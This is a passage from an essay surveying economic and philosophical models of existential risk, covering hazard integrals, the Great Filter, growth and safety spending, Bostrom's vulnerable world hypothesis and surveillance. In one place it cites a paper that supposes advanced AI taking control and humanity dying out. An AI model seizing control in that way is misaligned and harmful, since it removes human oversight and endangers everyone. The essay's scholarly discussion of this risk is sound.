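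Suppose an action reduces the risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years, and every year has the same value. According to the technical report's table, this adds about 4 hours to expected survival if risk is constant, 3.2 days if there is one perilous period, and 2.7 days if there are two. A second perilous period therefore reduces the gain by a bit less than a fifth, although the report's text puts the reduction at about 25%. The reduction is modest because a civilization with, say, an 80% chance of surviving a later peril loses at most a fifth of its expected future to it.

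Perils that keep returning do far more damage than a single one. If humanity faced one century at 20% risk and then 0.1% per century forever, it could expect to survive 800 centuries. If a century at 20% risk came back every hundred centuries, it could expect to survive about 277. Most people in that world would live in safe centuries and might reasonably think the time of perils was over. Thorstad's phrase "without exception" matters because a civilization that is safe 99% of the time can still lose most of its expected future to the dangerous 1%.

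### The silent sky

Other civilizations would be the best evidence of how long technological societies last, but astronomers have found none. Some people take this as a sign that such societies soon destroy themselves.

The usual framework is an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961 for the number N of civilizations in our galaxy that we could detect (not the N of Thorstad's model):

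N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

R* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p the fraction of them with planets, and n_e the number of habitable planets around each such star. Life appears on a fraction f_l of those planets, and intelligence evolves on a fraction f_i of the planets with life. A fraction f_c of intelligent species develops technology that we could detect, and L is the average number of years for which they stay detectable. If the factors before L multiply to about one per year, then N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy now, is about equal to L. A lifetime of a million years would mean a million civilizations, while a lifetime of a few centuries would mean a few hundred, scattered so thinly that we might easily miss them. On that assumption, the fact that we have detected none suggests that L is short.

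But L measures how long a civilization can be detected, and a society could stop leaking radio waves without dying. Searches have also covered only a small part of the possible directions, frequencies and times.

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson avoided both problems by asking about expansion instead of signals. A civilization that spread at 1% of the speed of light would cross the galaxy in about ten million years, a tiny fraction of its age. Yet nobody seems to have settled our neighbourhood or visibly rebuilt the stars. So at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilization that spreads across a galaxy must be extremely improbable. Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter. If it lies in our past, for example at the origin of life, we have already been lucky. If it lies ahead, nearly every civilization at our stage fails to expand, and self-destruction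 is an obvious possible reason.

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, replied that the silence is surprising only if we ignore how little we know about the factors in the equation. In their simplified example, there are 100 billion stars and nine factors, each with a best guess of 0.1. Multiplying the best guesses gives 100 civilizations, which makes an empty galaxy seem practically impossible. If each factor could equally well be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average is still 100 civilizations, but about one galaxy in five is empty, because several factors sometimes turn out small together.

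The real uncertainties are much larger, especially for the origin of life, where plausible estimates differ by many powers of ten. After accounting for these uncertainties and for the lack of any detected signal, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%. If life is that rare, we would detect no other civilizations however long civilizations last.

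Their answer weakens the inference to short lifetimes but doesn't remove it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that life is too rare for us to have neighbours, an independent 20% chance that technological civilizations are nearly always short-lived, and that we would see neighbours if they were common and long-lived. We would then see none in 60% of cases, and civilizations would be short-lived in a third of those, so seeing none should raise our estimate that they are short-lived from 20% to 33%. If the chance that life is rare were only 10%, the estimate would rise to 71%. This is why Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, hoped that probes would find no life on Mars. If life had begun there independently, that would suggest that life starts easily and make it more likely that the Great Filter is still ahead of us.

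## The view that growth shortens the danger

Thorstad doubts that growing wealth will make humanity safe, but according to Harris he considers this the best argument for a time of perils. The argument goes back to a 2019 draft by Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University. Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity might be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. If so, faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve the chances of survival in the long run. The economist Philip Trammell, who had mentored him on the draft, co-wrote the 2024 version, which uses a new model. In it, they argue that even people who care only about survival should usually welcome faster technological progress.

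They begin with a world in which the danger depends only on how advanced technology is. They then add a government that can pay for safety, and finally consider dangers that come from developing new technology.

### Less time at each level of technology

Call the level of technology A, and suppose each level has its own hazard rate, δ(A). A level can include dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as rapid vaccine development. If technology advances at speed Ȧ, a civilization takes a time dA/Ȧ to cross a small range of levels dA. Its cumulative risk is therefore

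H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ [δ(A)/Ȧ] dA,

where the second integral runs over all the levels still to come. Because the speed is in the denominator, crossing a range of levels twice as fast halves the risk incurred there. If a civilization takes a century to cross a range where the hazard is 0.2% per year, the cumulative risk is 0.2 and the chance of getting through is 82%. If it takes fifty years, the chance is 90%.

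In this model, the civilization has to cross the more dangerous levels whether or not it accelerates. People living through such an acceleration might well think it a mistake, since they would reach those levels sooner and see the yearly hazard rise.

If cumulative risk is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration in growth doesn't change that, though a permanent one might. Suppose the hazard is 1/A per century, where A is the level of technology and t is time in centuries. If A grows as 1 + t, the hazard falls too slowly for long-run survival, because the cumulative risk is still infinite. If A grows as (1 + t)², the cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 37%.

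Stagnation has the opposite effect, because any constant hazard is eventually fatal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and other hazards again. After enough repetitions, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

This reasoning gives no reason to think the hazard will ever fall. It also holds only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, which uses the growth rates described earlier, technology accelerates while safeguards improve on a fixed schedule, and civilization loses all chance of long-run survival.

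### Why a richer society would pay for safety

To explain why the hazard might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner, an idealized government that decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Technology now also sets the most that people could consume. The planner lets them consume a fraction x of it, so consumption is C = Ax. The sacrifice could take the form of spending on pandemic detection or bans on risky production methods. The hazard rate is

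δ = δ̄A^α x^β.

Here δ̄ sets the overall scale, α measures how steeply technology raises the hazard, and β measures how steeply sacrifices lower it. They make three assumptions:

- α is above zero, so technology always makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same.
- β is greater than α, so a society that froze its consumption and put all further growth into safety would see the hazard fall. Otherwise, it could survive only by letting consumption fall toward zero.
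- β is above 1, so the first sacrifices reduce the hazard most.

The planner's choice also depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At consumption C, the value of one more unit is proportional to C^(−γ). If consumption doubles, an extra unit is worth half as much when γ is 1, about 35% as much when γ is 1.5, and a quarter as much when γ is 2.

In a poor society, extra consumption is worth a lot, and a catastrophe would destroy a less valuable future. The planner therefore gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are rich, they lose little by consuming less and have more to protect, so the planner starts to trade consumption for safety and the hazard falls. This rise and fall is the existential risk Kuznets curve, named after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. *The Returns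 to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a related "pivot to safety" in earlier models by Charles Jones and Aschenbrenner, in which inventors choose between ordinary and protective technologies.

For long-run survival, the hazard also has to fall fast enough. Once the planner is paying for safety, the benefit of 1% more consumption must equal the cost of the extra risk. The benefit is proportional to C × C^(−γ), or C^(1−γ). The cost is proportional to the hazard times v, the value of civilization's future. The condition is

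C^(1−γ) = βδv.

If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good a year can be, however rich people become. The value of the future, v, then approaches a limit too, and the hazard, δ, must fall in proportion to C^(1−γ). Since consumption, C, grows exponentially, the hazard falls exponentially and cumulative risk is finite. If γ is exactly 1, v grows in proportion to time and the hazard falls as 1/t, which makes cumulative risk infinite. If γ is below 1, v eventually grows as fast as C^(1−γ), and the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. Civilization can therefore survive indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies in support of values above 1 and regard estimates of up to 2 as standard.

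When the planner sets safety policy, there are two further reasons to expect acceleration to reduce risk. Society becomes rich enough to pay for safety sooner. The prospect of a richer future also makes survival more valuable, so the planner may tighten policy before anyone is richer. In this model, higher productivity affects safety policy in much the same way as greater patience, which Ord hopes humanity will acquire.

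### How fast the simulated danger falls

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world in which technology grows by 2% a year, the planner discounts the future at 2% a year, γ is 1.5, α is 1 and β is 2. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and the present is year 75. They set the present hazard at about 0.1% per year to match Stern's figure. They chose parameters that put the hazard's peak around year 100 to make the illustration clear, so the peak some 25 years from now is not a forecast. In the simulation, the chance of surviving indefinitely from the present is about 65%.

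Their equations and parameters give approximately the following path.

| Years from the present | Hazard per year | Share of possible consumption given up | Consumption relative to the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11% | none | 1 |
| 25 | 0.18% | none | 1.6 |
| 125 | 0.11% | 71% | 3.5 |
| 225 | 0.07% | 92% | 7.6 |
| 325 | 0.04% | 97% | 17 |

The hazard takes about a century after the peak to return to its present level. Its long-run rate of decline is

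[(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)] × 2% = (0.5/2.5) × 2% = 0.4% per year,

so it halves only about every 173 years. If γ were 2, it would halve about every 104 years.

More than 90% of the cumulative risk comes after the peak, and more than half comes more than a century after it. The hazard takes roughly 1,200 years to fall from its peak to 0.1% per century, one of the levels Thorstad uses for a safe future. This period of danger is much longer than the few centuries Sagan and Ord have in mind. Civilization still has a good chance of surviving it because the hazard today is about 10% per century, half of what Thorstad assumes, and never gets much above 16%.

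Trammell and Aschenbrenner also calculate the effect of a sudden ten-year leap in technology today. The yearly hazard immediately rises by about 22%, but civilization skips ten years of risk, and its chance of long-run survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points. After the peak, the same leap would immediately lower the hazard by about 4%, because the planner would respond with larger sacrifices.

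Growth also has to stay fast enough. If technology grew only as a power of time, t^k, then with these parameters civilization would have no chance of surviving indefinitely unless k were above 5.

### When the danger comes from new steps

So far the model has covered only state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent step risk by multiplying the hazard by Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of technological development. The risk per unit of technological progress is then proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1).

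In Jones's Russian roulette model, ζ is 1 and speed doesn't change the total risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard but halves the time, so the total risk doubles. ζ might be this high if researchers ran so many experiments at once that nobody could check them properly. If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the total risk.

Acceleration is more favourable when a planner is already spending on safety. Speeding up briefly then lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), a threshold that equals 5 with the values from the simulation. This is partly because one safety measure can cover many experiments. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every laboratory in a region, however many are active. But each laboratory also needs its own safety equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates the savings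 from shared protection.

If step risk were the only kind, a complete halt would be safest. With state risk as well, both standing still and rushing are dangerous. In the December 2025 version, which puts this trade-off first, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster development increases both consumption and safety. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, they add that the best rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

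A simple case shows why. Suppose the state hazard is s at every level of technology and the step hazard is kg², where g is the speed of progress. Crossing one unit of technology takes a time 1/g, so the risk per unit is

(s + kg²)/g = s/g + kg.

This is lowest when g = √(s/k). If s is zero, the safest speed is zero, but any state risk makes it positive, and quadrupling the state risk doubles it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same distinction to AI, where slowing down adds time at risk but also allows more safety research.

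### Stagnation as a trap

The conclusion that a halt is dangerous doesn't depend on the planner. In *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, Aschenbrenner thinks stagnation is the risky option, so he rejects the usual choice between safe stagnation and risky growth.

MacAskill makes a similar argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He thinks technological progress could stall because new ideas are getting harder to find and the number of researchers may eventually shrink along with the population. Humanity might then have the means to destroy itself but lack the technology to protect itself. He compares humanity in this position to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope, who will tire and fall if he stays still. A civilization stuck with the technology of the 1920s, for example, would have had to keep burning fossil fuels because it had no adequate replacement.

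The trap is worse the higher the hazard at the level of technology where progress stops, and the longer the halt lasts. At Stern's 0.1% per year, a thousand years of stagnation would leave a 37% chance of survival. At 1% per century, Ord's estimate for the twentieth century, the chance would be about 90%. In the second case, stagnation might be less dangerous than the technologies it postponed, especially as Ord attributes most of the present risk to biotechnology and AI.

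The mathematical result assumes permanent stagnation, whereas *What We Owe the Future* considers stagnation that could end. A century-long pause with a risk of 0.1% per year would reduce the chance of survival by about 10%, and people could use the time to prepare. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* rejects the assumption that freezing technology would keep society as it is now, but treats the choice as one between two risks. It leaves open whether acceleration, a halt, or favouring protective technologies over dangerous ones would be safest.

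### Would policy respond as the model assumes?

Thorstad's main objection was to the 2020 draft, which linked existential risk to consumption. As Harris explains, Thorstad thinks the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. A laboratory that can engineer a pandemic is dangerous however much people consume. If consumption doesn't drive the risk, there is no strong reason to expect people to reduce the risk by consuming less.

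Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their current model is robust to this criticism. In that model, technology raises the hazard directly, and the planner lowers it by leaving some potential output unused or spending it on protection. This answers much of the objection, but they still assume that a large enough sacrifice can bring any danger close to zero. If a risk of 0.01% per year remained however much people sacrificed, cumulative risk would be infinite and long-run survival impossible. The sacrifices are also very large. In the simulation, people would have to give up 71% of possible consumption a century after the peak.

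Shulman raised a different objection in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about the first draft. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and they may keep doing so however rich they become. The model leaves out this danger because it assumes a single planner with no rivals. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh describes a similar problem in markets. A company that develops a powerful technology keeps much of the profit, while the benefits of protective technology spread to its rivals and to future generations. Growth could therefore increase dangerous capabilities faster than defences, as it does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample.

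Another critic, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, argues that acceleration is less attractive if risk is still low and the peak is very high, as it might be with advanced AI. In the model, a high peak is no reason to wait, because civilization has to cross it anyway and should do so quickly. But if people can use the low-risk years to build safeguards, waiting could lower the peak. The critic would prefer to spend a larger share of resources on safety without changing the growth rate. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the 2020 draft written with Trammell's input, considers some common objections weak but others strong enough that the draft shouldn't change people's views much.

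Trammell and Aschenbrenner make several of these concessions themselves. They assume optimal policy, and say that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of acceleration. They also cite Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk even by ordinary economic standards. But they think slowing technology across the board would help only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. In their model, growth reduces risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner, so their argument isn't a case against regulation. They support well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow general progress.

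### How much risk growth can justify

A society may also accept risk simply to become richer. In *The AI Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2024), Jones asks how long it should accept that risk. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of human extinction. People can stop using AI at any time, after which they keep their gains and face no further risk.

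They should continue while the growth rate exceeds the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value starts at 6, so the 10% gain exceeds the 6% loss. The value rises as people get richer, and they should stop when it reaches 10. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, during which consumption rises 57% and the chance of extinction is about 4%.

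When γ is above 1, even infinite wealth has limited value and justifies only a limited risk. *AI acceleration*, a commentary in the newsletter Faster, please!, points to the exception Jones makes for AI that lengthens lives. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years and AI would extend that to 80. If they cared only about the number of years, they would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death. But this kind of calculation leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent.

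Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly cautious conclusion about AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. They compare a future of great abundance with futures in which such AI takes control and humanity dies out, immediately or later. A planner with realistic aversion to risk would pay a great deal to reduce the chance of extinction, and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if that chance could not be brought to zero. This changes only if the benefit of extra consumption has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety.

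A γ above 1 therefore supports both sides of the argument. It makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's rich society willing to spend on safety, and it makes further wealth a poor reason to risk extinction. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens if people stop developing technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that the literature on this trade-off assumes stagnation is perfectly safe. If existing technologies already carry a substantial risk and new ones could reduce it, refusing to develop the new ones endangers lives as well as forgoing wealth.

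Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, considers spending on safety rather than halting development. If people would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, they should be willing to pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance. Leigh's lecture for the Australian Treasury reports that some versions of Jones's model justify spending 1% of GDP a year even if future generations are given no weight. In the main version that counts only people now alive, the figure is above 8%. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation spends nothing on safety for another 25 years, but they attribute this to the simple form of their hazard function. With a different function, the planner could start spending while the hazard was still rising.

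## The view that only much stronger governance ends the danger

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model can make everyone contribute to safety. No real government can do that, because each state controls only its own territory, and even there some people break the law. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), argues that these two gaps could let some future technology devastate civilization. Closing them would take far more effective policing within countries and far stronger global governance.

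This view dates back to the first atomic bombs. In a 1945 speech to the House of Lords, quoted in the reference entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned that "it is not enough to make war rare". He saw a real probability that London would be reduced to heaps of rubble unless the world abolished war. Russell was thinking of governments, but Bostrom also worries about individuals.

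### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

His main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the easy method secret, but to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why. A government could close every physics department,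 but the dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason. It could never confiscate all the glass and batteries.

In the optimistic version of this story, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without electricity under strict surveillance. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more, and the danger returns once people relearn how to make glass and generate electricity.

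The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this example. If people keep developing technology, they will at some point acquire capabilities that make the "devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
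- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, that is more than twice the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza, but humanity could recover from it. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if existential risk is low. Bostrom also defines a stricter version that refers to existential catastrophe, and only this version directly limits how long a civilization can survive. The difference between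 the two versions may be smaller than it looks, because if survivors rediscovered the easy bomb each time they rebuilt, civilization could lose most of its future without being wiped out.

He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Easy bombs are one of four kinds of vulnerability that Bostrom distinguishes.

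| Label | Example | Who causes the damage | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Easy nuclear bombs | Individuals or small groups | Preventive policing in every country |
| Type 2a | A safe nuclear first strike | A few powerful states | Global governance |
| Type 2b | Much worse global warming | Very many people, each doing slight harm | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
| Type 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | People who expect no harm | More caution before going ahead |

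During the Cold War, missile submarines made a nuclear first strike unattractive, because an attacker could not expect to find and sink them all. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped retaliation. Fear of being attacked would then have given even sane governments a reason to strike first.

No single person can cause much global warming. But if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary driving and heating might have warmed the planet by 15 or 20°C. Appeals to conscience would probably not prevent this. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person who does it a small part of their income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt half of humanity. If people became twice as altruistic and it took a saving of 2% to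 tempt them, the change would help only in the narrow range of cases where the saving lay between the two figures.

People can cause a catastrophe without intending any harm. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. But in 1954 a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 that American scientists expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. A similar mistake about the atmosphere could have ended life on Earth.

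### Why the number of people matters

The danger from individuals depends on how many people have the means to cause a catastrophe, how likely each is to try in a given year, and how likely an attempt is to succeed. If attempts are independent, the hazard rate is roughly the product of these three quantities.

Suppose a million people have the means, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year, and every attempt succeeds. The chance that a year passes safely is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. The chance of ten safe years in a row is about 1 in 22,000. If only 10,000 people had the means, 99% of years would be safe, but the chance of a safe century would still be only about 37%.

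Police would have to stop almost every attempt to make the first of these worlds safe. If they stopped 99% of attempts, the chance of a safe century would rise from almost zero to 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, they would have to stop 99.99% of attempts.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. This figure counts people rather than attempts per year, and many of them might never act or might fail. He notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. But Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), note that there have been very few acts of biological terrorism, and that the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States killed five people. They think it is important to find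 out whether attackers have lacked the ability or the will. If they have mainly lacked the ability, easier technology would remove the main protection against such attacks.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers would lower the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. For example, if the number needed for devastation could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold step equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers would matter only if the requirement lay between the old number and the new one. There is only a 5% chance of that.

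### Policing and global governance

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technological development as unrealistic, and regards permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. Researchers could, for instance, avoid work on using lasers to enrich uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for bombs being easier to build. But if destruction remains easier than defence even at the highest level of technology, this approach only delays the danger.

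That leaves policing and global governance. To show what extreme policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would use less than 1% of world GDP.

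False alarms would be a serious problem because plotters are so rare. If 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people were preparing an attack, and the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would tolerate imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each real plotter.

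Policing inside each country would not stop governments from attacking one another, and a single country that refused to monitor dangerous work in biology could endanger everyone else. So some vulnerabilities require global governance too. An international authority could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check, or keep its own arsenal to deter cheating.

Waiting to strengthen governance until the threat is obvious might not work. States have recognized the danger of nuclear weapons for decades and still have not gotten rid of them. A blogger could also work out how to misuse a newly published laboratory result, leaving governments hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, though he admits this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

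Readers often take this as a proposal. One commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a forum essay that argues against Bostrom, objects that the essay attributes to him positions he only analyses. Bostrom's paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. He concludes that the hypothesis adds one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is.

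The argument also supports narrower powers than those of an ordinary state. Police would need to suppress only acts that almost everyone condemns, and the global authority would need to settle only disputes that could end in devastation. But the argument does not require the authority to be legitimate. In theory, a single superpower that could impose its will on the world in an emergency would be enough.

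### The risk of permanent tyranny

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The economist Bryan Caplan examines this danger in another chapter of the volume Bostrom and Cirkovic edited. He asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, which killed more than 100 million civilians, did not last longer.

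Caplan thinks the totalitarian regimes in the Soviet Union and China changed because the old leaders died and their successors no longer wanted to make the sacrifices that total control required. Many senior officials had lost faith because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. He doesn't think failed policies brought totalitarian regimes down, since Stalin and Mao were secure in power while millions starved, and reform came later, when conditions were better. Nazi Germany fell only to foreign armies.

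A regime could shut out the rest of the world to keep its future leaders loyal, but it would then fall behind economically and militarily until its neighbours could overthrow it. A totalitarian world government could stagnate safely because it would have no neighbours to overthrow it or for its officials to compare it with. Caplan thinks new technology could remove the remaining weakness, through brain scans that expose sceptics within the party, genetic screening, or drugs that keep a dictator alive. He considers better surveillance of the public less important, since past totalitarian regimes already controlled the public. Advanced AI might also help to lock in such a regime.

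He gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He raises this to 25% if the number of countries falls to one and lowers it to 0.1% if the number does not fall. He offers these figures as guesses, but they allow a rough comparison. Suppose unification brought a 25% chance of lasting tyranny and removed every other existential risk. The chance of avoiding disaster over ten centuries would be 75%, the same as in a divided world with a constant risk of about 2.8% per century. At Ord's one in six per century, the divided world would have only a 16% chance of avoiding disaster, so unification would look much better. At 1% per century, the divided world would have a 90% chance, and unification would look worse.

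This comparison overstates the benefit of world government, which could not really remove every other risk, and overstates its harm by counting a thousand-year tyranny as permanent. It still shows that Caplan's warning and Bostrom's hypothesis can both be right, and that the choice between them depends on how dangerous the divided world is.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from tyranny better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy but might not stay one, and that no free country would then remain outside it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by its policies could not escape elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives some reason to doubt that a lasting tyranny could arise easily, since a regime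 would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, answers warnings about government by noting that "there are also risks of anarchy".

Caplan also worries that fear of catastrophe could lead to tyranny, because movements that demand great sacrifices to avert a grave danger have often become totalitarian. Such regimes can be bad at spotting disasters, since people under a dictator are afraid to report bad news, and the dictator may ignore it anyway, as Stalin did with overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

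### Collapse without a black ball

Even perfect policing would not help if civilization collapsed without an attacker. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim argues that individually harmless inventions can accumulate into systems so fragile that a large enough shock would make civilization collapse.

The basic mechanism is simple. If a system needs all of its N parts, and part i fails in a given year with probability F_i, the chance that the system fails is

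1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N).

With 100 parts that each have a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 10%. With 1,000 parts, it is 63%. If each of the 100 parts had an equally reliable, independent backup, the chance of a part and its backup both failing anywhere in the system would be about 0.01%. But a second copy of the same software usually has the same flaw, so it adds little protection.

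Farming shows how dependence grows. A family farm once needed people, draft animals and a blacksmith, and could borrow from its neighbours if something went wrong. A modern farm may rely on satellites, specialized chips and remote servers, which can fail for all farms at once. Such shared dependencies are also hard to see. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers that had tried to protect their supply chains discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory.

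Manheim needs several further assumptions to get from local failures to the collapse of civilization. People must be unable to return to simpler systems, perhaps because they have scrapped the old equipment and lost the skills. Failures must be rare enough for complexity to grow well past the point where repair is possible, and they must spread from one system to another or share a cause. He also expects companies to spend too little on resilience, because a company can lose no more than its own existence, while its failure may harm many others. Moderate spending could make matters worse by preventing the small failures that would have revealed the danger.

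Each assumption is plausible, but collapse is inevitable only if they all hold indefinitely. Computer networks, which Manheim himself discusses, are a counterexample because engineers designed them to survive failures and they mostly do. Great abundance could also make backups easier to maintain. And a collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if people never recovered. The argument is stronger as a reason to invest in resilience than as a prediction. The remedies it supports also differ from Bostrom's, since global governance and limits on some technologies would help but surveillance would not.

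### Human survival as a matter of security

Governments already spend heavily and accept strict measures for security. In *Existential security* (2020), the political scientist Nathan Sears argued that they should do the same for the survival of humanity. (He used "existential security" to mean an approach to policy, whereas Ord uses it to mean a condition of lasting low risk.) Sears thought that neither national security, which protects the state, nor human security, which protects individuals, was adequate against threats to everyone. Thinking in national terms could even increase the danger, as when one country's weapons lead its rivals to build more.

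Sears wanted policy to protect humankind across generations, mainly through mutual restraint and resilience. He relied on existing countries and global institutions, rather than on a world state, to do this. He later studied why they so often fail. According to the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he presented a paper on great-power rivalry and human survival the day before he died. He thought that states act on threats to human survival when the great powers agree, but fail to act when those powers are rivals.

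Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry responded in 2023 in an article also called *Existential security*. They welcomed Sears's attempt to define security in this field, but feared that powerful states would pursue their own interests in humanity's name. Sears drew on a theory in which leaders declare that something valued faces a threat to its existence, and so justify measures that people would not normally accept. Hobson and Corry ask who would make this declaration for humanity, given that colonial powers often did not count people they called savages as human. They also distinguish threats, which are direct and looming, from risks, which may be distant and uncertain. Emergency powers against a threat can end when it passes, but powers against anything that might one day become a threat have no obvious limit, and a "global security elite" could end up exercising them.

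Their criticism identifies a drawback that Bostrom's and Sears's arguments share, and it applies well before anyone creates a world government. It doesn't show that the dangers are small or that ordinary politics can handle them.

### Remedies short of a world state

Scholars of global governance disagree about how much centralization it requires. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes some who envisage a formal world state and others who prefer looser arrangements. It also reports that the political scientist Alexander Wendt considers a world government "inevitable". Several remedies are available without a world government.

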